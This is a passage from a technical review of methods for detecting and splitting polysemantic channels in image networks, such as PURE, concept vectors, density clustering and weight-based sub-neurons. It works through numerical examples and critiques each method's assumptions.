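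For the terrier and cylinder images, Hamblin and colleagues changed the procedure to take the gradient of only the strongest activation in each feature map, since that was the response they wanted to explain. They also replaced the correlation with the average change in activation, as a fraction of the original average, because a small set of uniformly high activations varies too little for a correlation to be useful. To compare the two circuits, they used the smallest version of each that kept this change below 15%. The same analysis also separated a second channel's responses to monkey faces and written text.

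Unlike the contribution vectors used for splitting, pruning can trace a response through several layers. But it needs a set of images, and Hamblin and colleagues had already sorted theirs into terriers and cylinders before looking for the circuits. Each contribution vector is computed for a single activation, so researchers can compute the vectors first and then use them to find the groups.

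## Deciding which channels have more than one meaning

Researchers can sort any channel's contribution vectors into two groups, even if the channel has only one meaning, so they need a way to tell which channels are worth splitting. Dreyer and colleagues compare a channel's reference images, Hesse and colleagues compare its contribution vectors for different classes of photograph, and Bağcı and colleagues leave the decision to a clustering algorithm.

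### Comparing the reference images

Dreyer and colleagues pass a channel's cropped reference images through CLIP, which turns each crop into a list of numbers called an embedding. Crops that look alike should get similar embeddings. The distance between two crops is the straight-line distance between their embeddings:

distance = √(sum of the squared differences between matching entries)

They then divide the embeddings into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that always returns as many clusters as the user asks for, and calculate how far apart the clusters are:

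separation = average distance between crops in different clusters − average distance between crops in the same cluster

For example, suppose each embedding were a single number. If a channel's crops were at 0, 1, 9 and 10, k-means would pair 0 with 1 and 9 with 10. The average distance would be 9 between the clusters and 1 within them, so the separation would be 8. If the crops were at 0, 1, 2 and 3, with no obvious gap, the separation would still be 2 − 1 = 1. Channels with one meaning can therefore have a positive separation too, so deciding whether a channel has more than one meaning depends on how large its separation is.

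The second-to-last layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels. For most of them, clustering made the crops within each cluster somewhat more alike. For "a few hundred", the improvement was markedly larger, which Dreyer and colleagues take as a sign of polysemanticity. One of these channels responds to dog faces and to text or horizontal lines. They set no cut-off, so "a few hundred" is only a rough reading of the distribution. They also judged three of five randomly picked channels to be polysemantic, a much higher share than a few hundred out of 2,048, but five channels are too few to estimate a proportion.

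Using two clusters can hide a third meaning. Suppose a channel has three meanings with two crops each, and crops are 1 apart if they share a meaning and 9 apart if they don't. K-means has to put two of the meanings in the same cluster, which raises the average distance within clusters to about 5.6. The separation is then only 3.4, compared with 8 for a channel with two equally distinct meanings. Something like this seems to have happened with channel 1177 of ResNet-50. Its crops were far apart overall, but splitting them into two clusters reduced the distances only a little, apparently because the channel has three meanings.

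A later score avoids part of this problem. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, also form two clusters, but they add up the embeddings in each and calculate one minus the cosine similarity of the two sums. The score is 1 whether a channel has two or three meanings, if their embeddings are at right angles to one another. A channel with three such meanings is therefore flagged, but the number of meanings can't be read from the score. They also showed people the 20 image patches that most strongly activated a channel and asked how many themes they saw. The new score agreed with the answers better than a score based on how much more alike the images became after clustering.

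Another option is to try several numbers of clusters and keep the one that gives the clearest separation. Gupta and Kumar (2025) try two to five in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, and keep two or three for most of their high-scoring channels. They combine the separation score with two others, which measure whether the clusters match class labels and whether CLIP can give each cluster a distinct name.

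Their results are hard to rely on, however. To find out what separation would arise by chance, they rotated all the embeddings together, but this left every distance unchanged and so could not show what a channel without clusters would look like. The ranking of channels was also unstable, with a correlation of only 0.42 between rankings based on 40 and 50 image patches per channel.

All of these scores can also flag a channel that has only one meaning. Channel 271 of ResNet-50 appears to detect triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP puts the dogs and the windmills in separate clusters because they are different objects, even though the channel may be responding to the same shape in both.

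### Comparing the inputs for two classes

Hesse and colleagues first use the photographs' class labels to find channels that are relevant to at least two classes. For each photograph, they use activation times gradient to measure how much each channel in the layer contributes to the network's score for the correct class. A channel is relevant to a class if it contributes more than 3% of the total in more than 75% of the class's training photographs. With 2,048 channels, an equal share would be about 0.05%, so the threshold is about 60 times an equal share.

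A channel that is relevant to two classes may still have only one meaning. For example, it could detect a feature that two breeds of dog share. To check, Hesse and colleagues average the channel's contribution vectors within each class and call the result the class's *average relevance vector*. If the cosine similarity of the two averages is below a threshold γ, which they set to 0.5, the channel is *γ-polysemantic* for that pair of classes.

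The invented channel from the previous section had the contribution vector (6, 2, 0, 0, 1) for a car and (0, 0, 6, 2, 1) for a cat. If these were the averages for two classes, their cosine similarity of 0.02 would make the channel γ-polysemantic. A second breed of cat might have the average (0, 0, 5, 3, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the first cat vector, so the channel would not be γ-polysemantic for the two breeds. The clock-and-cauliflower channel is only narrowly γ-polysemantic, with a cosine similarity of 0.47.

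Hesse and colleagues chose the threshold using WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of categories. Two words have high WordNet similarity if few steps separate them in the hierarchy, as with two breeds of dog. For every pair of classes that shared a relevant channel, they plotted the WordNet similarity of the class names against the cosine similarity of the average relevance vectors. Almost all pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.5 had very low WordNet similarity, so the researchers chose 0.5 to include as many channels as possible while leaving out those that respond to something the two classes share. They also picked the 3% and 75% thresholds by hand.

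The WordNet check is useful because it doesn't depend on the network. But it compares what words mean, while a channel responds to how things look. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues found that one version of ResNet-50 uses the same mop-like feature to recognise both mops and Komondors, a dog breed with a white, corded coat. A dog and a mop are far apart in WordNet, but a channel that detects this texture has one meaning. The check is also little help with unrelated classes whose cosine similarity is above 0.5, which the test would miss.

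Because it relies on class labels, the test also cannot separate two meanings that occur in the same class. For the InceptionV1 channel 4e:55, comparing a cat class with a car class might separate the cats from the cars, but the average for the cat class would mix faces with legs. The test has no direct way to find a meaning that matches no class, such as the crowds of people that activate one ResNet-50 channel.

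### Leaving the decision to the clustering algorithm

Bağcı and colleagues group each unit's contribution vectors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points and determines the number of groups from the data. It can leave scattered points ungrouped. If it finds only one group, the unit stays whole, so there is no separate screening step.

This method needs neither class labels nor a fixed number of clusters, so it can find three meanings in a channel or two meanings in a class. But the user still has to choose a minimum group size. By default, Bağcı and colleagues require at least 1,000 activations, so a meaning with fewer collected activations cannot form its own group. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) also set a minimum. They cluster 100 images per channel and discard groups of fewer than five. In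 a channel that responded to apples and sports, this removed a small group of net-like images.

The settings strongly affect the outcome. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted the minimum group size and the number of activations to make the total number of sub-neurons roughly match the size of the sparse autoencoders they compared against. For the last layer of DINOv2, different settings gave an average of about 4, 8 or 11 sub-neurons per original unit, so the number of groups can't be read as a count of the unit's meanings.

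The share of channels that appear polysemantic also varies widely between studies. With the settings that gave about four sub-neurons per unit, Bağcı and colleagues split 673 of the layer's 768 units, or 88%. O'Mahony and colleagues found some polysemanticity in most of the channels they examined in one layer of their network. In ResNet-50, a much smaller share stood out, a few hundred of 2,048. The studies used different networks and different standards for what counts as a separate meaning. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to aeroplanes and airports, which could have two meanings or the single meaning "aviation".

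### Weak activations and missing images

A meaning can also go unnoticed because it activates the channel only weakly. Suppose a channel's activation reaches 10 for dogs and 4 for cars. If the collection contains at least 100 photographs of dogs that activate the channel above 4, all 100 reference images will show dogs, and the channel will look monosemantic however the researchers compare them. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge this limitation of their test, which uses the 50 strongest patches.

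Collecting more activations helps. In their main experiment on DINOv2, Bağcı and colleagues use 400,000 per unit, out of roughly 2.6 million that they sampled from ImageNet, so they include responses well below the strongest. Hesse and colleagues average over all the training photographs of a class, so they also include weaker activations. But a weak response is unlikely to provide 3% of the total contribution to a class score, so their first step may exclude it.

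A test can find only the meanings that appear in its images. Gupta and Kumar, for instance, used Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, to examine a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If one of a channel's meanings appeared only in the other 800 classes, their test would miss it. Bağcı and colleagues note that the choice of images determines which concepts their method can extract. Splitting channels in a network for medical scans would require medical scans, because photographs of everyday objects might never activate the relevant features.

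### The assumption behind the tests

Hesse et al. and Bağcı et al. use differences in the upstream channels to decide whether a channel has several meanings, so their tests already rely on the hypothesis behind splitting.

| | Similar upstream channels | Different upstream channels |
|---|---|---|
| One meaning | Leave whole (correct) | Split (wrong) |
| Several meanings | Leave whole (wrong) | Split (correct) |

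A detector for dog heads facing left or right could fall in the top right cell, and so could the concentric-circle detector that Hamblin and colleagues studied. A channel whose inputs already mix cats with cars would be in the bottom left. Neither test can detect these errors, because each shows only which column a channel is in. If researchers use such a test to select polysemantic channels and then find that those channels have distinct upstream inputs, they learn nothing about the hypothesis, because they selected the channels for that property.

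Hesse and colleagues justify their test partly by observing that similar concepts should produce similar activations in the previous layer. If so, different upstream activations would indicate different concepts. But different concepts could also produce similar upstream activations, and the test could miss polysemantic channels where this happens. Hesse and colleagues define γ-polysemanticity as one kind of polysemanticity and say that their method does not apply directly to others.

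Testing the hypothesis requires a measure of meaning that does not use the upstream channels. WordNet provides one for pairs of classes, and its agreement with the average relevance vectors is some evidence that upstream differences reflect meaning. CLIP provides one for individual images, though it may not be reliable. Researchers could use CLIP to select channels whose images fall into two clear groups, then count how often the contribution vectors form the same two groups.

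Dreyer and colleagues compare groups of reference images based on contribution vectors with groups based on CLIP, but they describe disagreements only as individual cases. In channels 614 and 1055 of ResNet-50, reference images from a single class (lacewings in one channel and buckeyes in the other) had very similar contribution vectors, and clustering the vectors produced groups that did not match CLIP's.

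## Sorting a channel's activations into virtual neurons

PURE, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, sorts a channel's reference images into groups with similar contribution vectors. It has four steps:

1. Find the 100 photographs that activate the channel most strongly.
2. Compute a contribution vector for each photograph, going back one layer.
3. Divide the vectors into clusters with k-means. Each cluster's average vector, called its centroid, stands for one virtual neuron.
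4. For a new photograph, compute the contribution vector and assign the photograph to the nearest centroid.

K-means starts with a set of centroids, often picked at random from the vectors. It assigns every vector to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

The invented channel from the earlier sections has inputs that detect wheels, windows, cat eyes, whiskers and shiny surfaces. In this example, two photographs of cars have the contribution vectors (6, 2, 0, 0, 1) and (4, 2, 0, 0, 1), and two of cats have (0, 0, 6, 2, 1) and (0, 0, 4, 2, 1). Grouping these vectors into two clusters gives the centroids (5, 2, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 5, 2, 1). A new photograph with the vector (5, 0, 0, 0, 1) is 2 away from the first centroid and 7.3 away from the second, so it joins the car cluster.

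The fourth step always assigns one of the two labels, so if the channel also responded to a third subject that was missing from the reference images, PURE would still label a photograph of that subject as a car or a cat.

### Examples from real channels

Dreyer and colleagues applied PURE to the second-to-last layer of several ResNets, mostly with two clusters per channel. In ResNet-50, channel 1381 responds to printed letters and orcas, and channel 915 to badgers and to the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. Another channel responds to lipsticks and boars. In each case, PURE put the two subjects in different clusters.

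The opening example is a channel whose images separate into shaggy dogs and mazes. This example is less clear-cut, because long hair and mazes both contain dense, winding lines, and the channel might detect something they share. The contribution vectors still show that the two subjects activate the channel through different inputs.

PURE also divides channels that have only one meaning. Channel 1 of ResNet-50 responds to chains and channel 160 to seashores, so splitting either produces two virtual neurons with much the same meaning. Two clusters are too few for channel 141, which seems to have three meanings.

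### Grouping by the activations of a whole layer

In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, published a year before PURE, O'Mahony and colleagues used clustering to separate a channel's meanings. They compared photographs by the activations of all the channels in the same layer rather than by contributions.

They studied Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1, and mainly a layer near its end with 2,048 channels. They averaged each channel's activations over all positions, so each photograph became a list of 2,048 numbers, and took the 100 photographs that most strongly activated the channel of interest. They chose the number of clusters using agglomerative clustering, which starts with each photograph in its own cluster and merges the two closest clusters until the remaining ones are further apart than a chosen threshold. They then ran k-means with that number of clusters,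 because its centroids make it easy to find and remove photographs that fit their cluster badly.

Finally, they averaged the activations of the photographs left in each cluster and scaled the result to length 1. This "concept vector," as they call it, is a direction in the layer's activation space, and a photograph's score along it measures how strongly the photograph matches the cluster.

For channel 35, which responds to apples and sports, the procedure produced one concept vector for each and discarded 48 of the 100 photographs. Optimising an image for the apple vector produced round shapes with a hollow for the stem, and the sports vector produced large green areas like playing fields. Optimising for the original channel produced an unintelligible image. The researchers also showed eight people images that scored highly on concept vectors from the first eight channels in the layer, mixed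 with an intruder from another vector. The participants picked out the intruder every time. The test was small, but it suggests that the groups made sense to people.

However, a concept vector is not a part of the channel. The apple vector mixes all the channels active on the apple photographs, so another picture of an apple could score highly on it even if channel 35 were inactive. The vector describes the activity that accompanies channel 35's response to apples, but does not show which inputs produced that response.

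### Contributions against activations

Dreyer and colleagues compared the two approaches on ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. They clustered each channel's 100 reference images once by contribution vectors and once by the whole layer's activations, then used CLIP to measure how similar the cropped images were within and between groups. They also clustered the crops with DINOv2 as an ideal visual grouping for reference.

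Contribution vectors gave better-separated groups than activations in all three networks, with two, three, four or five clusters. The results came close to those from DINOv2, which requires more computation because every image must be cropped and run through a second network. PURE needs only a partial backward pass through the original network, which is slightly more work than reading off activations.

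Contribution vectors have the advantage of leaving out background objects that do not affect the channel. For channel 1028, which responds to vegetation on the horizon, clustering by activations could produce an aeroplane group and a boat group, although the channel responds to neither.

Activations also failed when many reference images came from one class. For channel 143 of ResNet-50, the photographs of custard apples had such similar activations that they formed one cluster, and all the other images went into the second. The same happened with Japanese paper screens in channel 385. Contribution vectors can fail in the same way, as they did for the lacewing and buckeye channels, but on average they separated the images better.

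Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, found a similar advantage in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Foote multiplied each neuron's inputs by its weights, which gives the exact contribution vector, and used the results to cluster the text passages that activated the neuron. Compared with using the unweighted inputs, this reduced the typical distance within clusters from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73. This is weaker evidence than the ResNet comparison because Foote seems to have measured each set of distances in its own space, without an independent measure such as CLIP.

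The ResNet comparison has limits too. Dreyer and colleagues used k-means with the same number of clusters for every kind of vector, so they tested the choice of vector but not the full method of O'Mahony and colleagues, which also removes outliers. They evaluated the groups on the same 100 images they had clustered, so they did not test how new photographs would be assigned. CLIP can also separate images that the network treats alike, as it may have done with the toy windmills and dogs' ears. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether a split should follow visual differences or the differences that matter to the network. If it should follow the latter, a correct method could score badly on this test.

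### Choosing the number of groups

Too few clusters leave unrelated meanings together, and too many split one meaning across several clusters. In the ResNet experiments, using more clusters generally made the images within each cluster more alike, but it often made different clusters more alike too. That would happen if the extra clusters were splitting single meanings, and Dreyer and colleagues take it as a sign that most channels are fairly monosemantic.

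With a distance threshold, like the one O'Mahony and colleagues used, the user doesn't set the number of groups directly but still has to choose the threshold. Channel 1 in their study responds to underwater scenes, some of which show scuba divers. A threshold between about 14 and 17 separates the divers from general scenes such as coral, and a higher one puts them all in a single group. Both groupings are reasonable, and O'Mahony and colleagues present this choice as a benefit because users can decide how finely to divide a concept.

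A silhouette score offers a more automatic choice. For each image, it compares *a*, the average distance to the other images in its cluster, with *b*, the average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

An image's silhouette score is close to 1 if the image is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, and negative if it is closer to another cluster. For four images at 0, 1, 9 and 10 on a line, two clusters give an average score of about 0.89. Splitting 9 and 10 into separate clusters lowers the average to 0.44, since an image alone in its cluster scores zero by convention. Gupta and Kumar used this score to choose the number of clusters for CLIP embeddings, and it also works on contribution vectors. The score requires at least two clusters, so it cannot by itself show that a channel should stay whole.

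### Density-based clustering

K-means assigns every vector to a cluster, even vectors that don't belong in any. It is designed to minimise the total squared distance between the vectors and their cluster centroids. Suppose the vectors were single numbers: 0, 1, 2, 9, 10, 11 and 30. With two clusters, the best solution puts the outlier, 30, by itself, which forces the two obvious groups into one cluster, for a total of 125.5. Separating the low numbers from the rest gives 304.

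A density-based algorithm groups points that are close together. If it required at least three points with gaps of no more than 1.5 between neighbours, it would group 0, 1 and 2 together, and 9, 10 and 11 together, and leave 30 ungrouped. Bağcı and colleagues use HDBSCAN, which builds a hierarchy of the groups that appear at different distances and selects from it, rather than depending on a single distance like 1.5. It also gives each vector a membership probability, so vectors that fit a group poorly have less influence on its average.

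The DINOv2 units that Bağcı and colleagues illustrate have between one and eight groups. Besides setting a minimum group size, the researchers configure HDBSCAN to select the smallest groups, at the ends of the hierarchy's branches, rather than broader groups that persist over a wide range of distances. This makes it easier to separate related meanings, but also easier to split a single meaning. Replacing HDBSCAN with k-means slightly improved one of the three purity scores in their tests.

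Rare meanings are difficult for all of these methods. Foote describes a neuron in GPT-2 small whose main behaviour appeared almost 50 times as often as a second one. A sample of 100 activations would contain about two examples of the second behaviour, fewer than the minimum of five that O'Mahony and colleagues set. To capture more variety, Foote kept the first 100 examples that reached at least 75% of a neuron's maximum activation, instead of the 100 strongest.

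### When one meaning splits in two

Even a good algorithm cannot guarantee that each group is a separate meaning. A car seen from the side might activate the invented channel through its wheels, with a contribution vector of (6, 0, 0, 0, 1). A car seen from the front might activate it through its windscreen, with (0, 4, 0, 0, 1). Only the shiny surface appears in both, so their cosine similarity is 1 ÷ (√37 × √17), or 0.04, which is nearly as low as the 0.02 between the original car and cat.

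Suppose the channel's 100 reference images consist of these two views and a set of cats:

| Photographs | Number | Contribution vector |
|---|---|---|
| Cars from the side | 60 | (6, 0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Cars from the front | 20 | (0, 4, 0, 0, 1) |
| Cats | 20 | (0, 0, 6, 2, 1) |

With three clusters, k-means separates the three rows exactly, and the silhouette score is 1, the maximum. The channel then appears to have three meanings instead of two.

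Asking for two clusters produces a worse result. The total squared distance is 780 if all the cars are grouped together, but only 560 if the front views are grouped with the cats. K-means therefore puts the side views in one cluster and mixes car fronts with cats in the other. Normalising the vectors does not help, because the totals become 28.8 and 19.2, and the mixed grouping still has the lower one. This happens because there are 60 side views, and moving their centroid towards the front views would add a little distance to each.

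Photographs from intermediate angles might prevent the false split. A car seen from a corner could have the vector (3, 3, 0, 0, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.72 with both the side view and the front view. With enough such photographs, a density-based algorithm could group the two views together and keep the cats separate. But this works only if such photographs exist and activate the channel strongly enough to be in the collection. For the dog-head circuit, connecting the left and right profiles would require enough photographs of dogs facing partly towards the camera.

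The same question can arise with real channels. PURE split one ResNet-50 channel into two virtual neurons, one for white spots on dark, round objects and one for white spots on birds' wings. These could be two meanings, or a single meaning, "white spots", that occurs on different objects. The contribution vectors cannot show which is correct, so a person has to look at the images or compare them with a separate measure of meaning.

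### Clustering by circuit in language models

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with PURE, later applied the same idea to features from transcoders, which are learned replacements for some of a language model's layers. For each text that activated a feature, the researchers listed the earlier features and attention heads (components that carry information between words) that contributed most. They measured the similarity of two texts as the number of contributors on both lists divided by the number on at least one, and grouped similar texts with a density-based algorithm.

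In the language model Gemma-2-2B, the average number of groups per feature was 1.05 in the first layer, 4.5 in layer 7 and about 3 in layers 12 and 21. Transcoders are meant to produce features with one meaning each, so the higher averages could reflect remaining polysemanticity or false splits. At least one feature was split falsely. It responded to colour words, often in descriptions of clothing, and the default setting divided it into white clothes and green or black containers, with a grey mouse and some white flowers as outliers. A slightly looser setting kept all of these together. Golimblevskaia and colleagues consider the single group clearer because all the texts shared upstream features for colours and materials. They report that their default setting often divides features this way.

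*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) shows that different circuits can serve the same purpose, even within what a person would call one task. One of its tasks gives a model a list of objects and the boxes that contain them, then asks what is in a particular box. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list reproduced 93% of the model's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

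When Rai and colleagues clustered examples by their circuits, they could separate the task variants that differed most. For subtler differences, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups. A standard rule for choosing the number of clusters also produced too many on these smaller datasets, so they set the number by hand. They treat the clusters as hypotheses to test, and it seems right to treat virtual neurons the same way.

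Including meaning in the clustering can help guard against false splits. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) does this for possible continuations of a text. It gives each continuation one vector for its meaning and another for the features that produced it, and looks for groups that are consistent in both. An image version could combine contribution vectors with CLIP embeddings, but it would inherit CLIP's tendency to group images by object.

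### What a virtual neuron cannot do

A virtual neuron has no incoming weights to inspect or change, and no activation of its own. An invented activation, such as the channel's value when an image falls in the cat group and zero otherwise, would be a poor target for optimising an image. Within the cat group, its gradient would be the same as the original channel's, so optimisation could add wheels as easily as whiskers. With enough wheels, the image would cross into the car group and the value would drop to zero.

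Suppressing one meaning is just as awkward. Suppose a photograph shows a cat in front of a car, and its contribution vector is (4, 1, 6, 2, 2). The contributions add up to 15, and the channel's bias of −1 brings the activation to 14. The centroids from the first example place this photograph in the cat group. Setting the channel to zero for every photograph in that group would remove the whole activation, including the 5 that came from the car's wheels and windows.

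Bağcı and colleagues class concept vectors as virtual too, and say that neither kind of split directly supports visualisation or editing. This is slightly too strong for concept vectors. O'Mahony and colleagues optimised images for them, which is possible because a direction has a value for any image. But the apple and sports vectors do not add up to channel 35, so changing activations along either one would also alter other channels in the layer. Removing the cat's share of an activation while keeping the car's requires units that divide the channel's own weights between them.

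## Building the split into the weights with class labels

Hesse and colleagues build units that divide a channel's weights between two meanings. They start with a γ-polysemantic channel, one whose upstream inputs differ markedly between two classes of photographs.

### The new layer

They insert a new layer between the channel's layer and the one before it. The new layer is a copy of the channel's layer, except that three channels replace the one they are splitting: an explicit sub-neuron for each class and a *residual channel*. If the layer has 2,048 channels, the new one has 2,050. Every copied channel passes its value unchanged to its counterpart in the original layer. The split channel receives a combination of the three new ones:

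original pre-activation = sub-neuron 1 + sub-neuron 2 − residual

All three start with the full set of incoming weights of the original channel. Hesse and colleagues then delete some of these connections, or edges, by setting their weights to zero. Sub-neuron 1 loses its edge from an upstream channel if

ρ × average contribution for class 2 > average contribution for class 1

The margin ρ lies between 0 and 1. If both contributions are positive and ρ is 0.5, sub-neuron 1 loses the edge only if the upstream channel contributes more than twice as much to class 2 as to class 1. If ρ is 1, it loses the edge whenever the contribution to class 2 is larger. The same test with the classes swapped determines which edges sub-neuron 2 loses. The residual channel keeps only the edges that both sub-neurons keep.

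The invented channel from the earlier sections has average contribution vectors of (6, 2, 0, 0, 1) for cars and (0, 0, 6, 2, 1) for cats. With ρ = 0.5, the car sub-neuron loses the edge from the cat-eye detector, because 0.5 × 6 is more than 0, but keeps the edge from the shiny-surface detector, because 0.5 × 1 is less than 1.

| Upstream channel | Original weight | Car sub-neuron | Cat sub-neuron | Residual (subtracted) |
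|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Window | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat eye | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Whisker | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shiny surface | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bias | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Both sub-neurons contain the shiny-surface weight and the bias, so adding the sub-neurons counts these twice. Subtracting the residual removes the extra copy. Suppose a third photograph shows a car and a cat, with twice as much shiny surface as either of the first two, so that its contribution vector is (6, 2, 6, 2, 2).

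| Photograph | Car sub-neuron | Cat sub-neuron | Residual | Combined | Original pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 + 0 − 0 = 8 | 8 |
| Cat | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 + 8 − 0 = 8 | 8 |
| Both | 9 | 9 | 1 | 9 + 9 − 1 = 17 | 17 |

This split allows a kind of edit that virtual neurons do not. Setting the cat sub-neuron to zero on the third photograph leaves 9 − 1 = 8, the same value as for the car alone. This match is guaranteed only if the network combines the three values before it applies the ReLU.

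### Inhibitory edges

The rule can also remove an inhibitory edge from the sub-neuron for the class on which that edge is active. Suppose the invented channel also had a weight of −1 from a road detector whose activation is 1 on the car photograph and 0 on the cat photograph. The original pre-activation for the car would be 7. The road detector's average contribution is −1 for cars and 0 for cats. The car average is below the threshold of ρ × 0, so the rule removes the edge from the car sub-neuron and keeps it in the cat sub-neuron. On the car photograph, the car sub-neuron gives 8, which is 114% of the original, and the cat sub-neuron gives −1.

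The total is still correct, but the cat sub-neuron now carries an inhibition that belongs to cars. Switching off the cat sub-neuron would raise the channel's response to the car from 7 to 8.

An edge that inhibits both classes can cause an error. If a sky detector contributed −2 on average for each class, then with ρ at 0.5 both tests would delete its edge, because 0.5 × −2 = −1, which is greater than −2. The edge would then be missing from all three new channels, and their combined value would be 2 too high whenever the detector contributed −2. Hesse and colleagues say the construction recovers the original activation, but they do not discuss this case. A simple fix would be to keep any edge that both tests would delete.

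### Choosing the margin

Hesse and colleagues choose ρ automatically for each split. They try different values on the training photographs of the two classes and keep the one that maximises

average of (|sub-neuron 1| ÷ |sub-neuron 2|) over class 1 + average of (|sub-neuron 2| ÷ |sub-neuron 1|) over class 2

Here |sub-neuron 1| means the sum of the sub-neuron's absolute activations over all positions in the photograph. The score is high if each sub-neuron responds much more strongly to its own class than the other sub-neuron does.

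In the original example, every ρ above 0 gives the same split. The choice of ρ matters if an upstream channel contributes to both classes but more to one. Suppose the shiny-surface detector contributed 3 for cars and 2 for cats. With ρ at 0.5, both sub-neurons keep the edge. The car and cat sub-neurons then give 10 and 2 on the car photograph and 1 and 9 on the cat photograph, so the score is 10/2 + 9/1 = 14. With ρ at 0.8, the cat sub-neuron loses the edge, because 0.8 × 3 is more than 2. The sub-neurons then give 10 and −1 on the car photograph and 1 and 7 on the cat photograph, and the score rises to 10/1 + 7/1 = 17. The method would choose 0.8 over 0.5, even though the cat sub-neuron then responds less strongly to cats than the original channel did.

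One weakness of this score is that it averages ratios. If one sub-neuron's activation is close to zero on a few photographs, the ratios for those photographs become very large and can almost entirely determine the choice of ρ.

### Digital clocks and cauliflowers

Hesse and colleagues tested the method on the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They split the channels using the training images and evaluated the resulting channels on the validation images.

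The main example is channel 1660, the clock-and-cauliflower channel, whose cosine similarity of 0.47 is just below the threshold of 0.5. After the split, one sub-neuron responded to validation photographs of clocks much like the original channel and barely responded to cauliflowers, while the other did the reverse.

The image patches that most strongly activated the original channel included both subjects, while those for each sub-neuron showed only one. The researchers displayed six of the top 16 patches, split evenly between the classes if both were present, so readers cannot tell from the display how often each subject occurred.

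They also optimised an image for each unit using MACO. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) developed this method in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* because older ones produced images full of fine-grained noise on large modern networks. Any image can be described as a sum of wave patterns, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks fall). MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average in natural photographs and adjusts only the phases, so the optimisation cannot add an unnatural amount of fine detail.

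The original channel's image mixed cauliflower patterns with parts of digital clocks. The sub-neurons' images were cleaner, but the clock image still contained faint cauliflower patterns. These probably come from the sub-neuron itself, since MACO does not use a trained image generator that might add objects of its own.

Hesse and colleagues suggest that the patterns remain because the two sub-neurons still share edges. The residual channel corrects the total, but each sub-neuron still contains every shared edge. An image optimised for one sub-neuron reflects all of that sub-neuron's weights, so in the invented example, an image optimised for the cat sub-neuron could contain shiny surfaces.

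### Averages over all the selected channels

The researchers then split every channel in the layer that met their definition of polysemanticity, but they do not report how many did. For each channel, they divided the activations of the new channels by the activation of the original. They included only photographs on which the original channel supplied more than 3% of the total contribution to the class score, because the relevant concept may be missing from the others.

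| Photographs | Sub-neuron 1 | Sub-neuron 2 | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Class 2 | −21% | 125% | 0% |

(The paper's text swaps the −9% and the −21%, but the arrangement in its table, used here, comes closer to adding up.)

On average, each sub-neuron responds strongly to its own class and slightly negatively to the other. The road detector in the invented example showed the same pattern, so inhibitory edges that moved to the other sub-neuron could explain why the figures for a sub-neuron's own class exceed 100% and those for the other class fall below zero.

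If the split is exact, the two sub-neurons minus the residual should equal 100% in each row. The totals are about 105% and 104%, a larger gap than rounding can explain. Deleting inhibitory edges from all three channels would raise the totals, but we cannot tell from the published averages whether this happened. Bağcı and colleagues, who include Hesse, class the method as lossless in their later comparison of methods.

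The residual's tiny average does not fully support Hesse and colleagues' conclusion that the residual carries very little information and may not need an explanation. In the invented example, the residual is zero on both the car and the cat because the shiny surface's contribution of 1 cancels the bias of −1, but the shared edge is still active and affects both sub-neurons. Positive and negative contributions from many shared edges could cancel in the same way. The average also covers only photographs from the two classes used for the split.

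### How much of the selectivity is built in

The sub-neurons are highly selective partly because of how they are constructed. The researchers delete from each one the edges that contribute more to the other class, then choose the ρ that makes the two responses differ most.

The procedure can therefore produce some selectivity even in a channel with one meaning. Suppose a dog detector has four upstream channels and no bias, with average contributions of (3, 2, 3, 2) for one breed and (2, 3, 2, 3) for another. These vectors have a high cosine similarity of 0.92. With ρ at 1, one sub-neuron keeps the first and third edges and the other keeps the other two. Each sub-neuron then supplies 60% of the response to its own breed and 40% of the response to the other.

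Hesse and colleagues would not split this channel, because they require a cosine similarity below 0.5. That requirement also favours high scores, since it selects channels whose upstream inputs already differ greatly between the classes. A channel with one meaning could pass if two separate upstream circuits activate it. If one class consisted of cars seen from the side, with the vector (6, 0, 0, 0, 1), and another of cars seen from the front, with (0, 4, 0, 0, 1), each sub-neuron would give 100% of the original activation on its own class and 0% on the other. The split would be perfectly selective even though both sub-neurons detect cars.

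Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call the general problem circular analysis, or "double dipping", which means using the same data to define a measurement and to draw conclusions from it. Hesse and colleagues avoid the most direct form by measuring selectivity on validation photographs. Their results show that the split is not merely an accident of the training set, since it carries over to new photographs of the same classes. But these photographs come from the two classes that the sub-neurons were built to separate, so they cannot show whether each sub-neuron has a single meaning, or how it responds to the other 998 classes in ImageNet.

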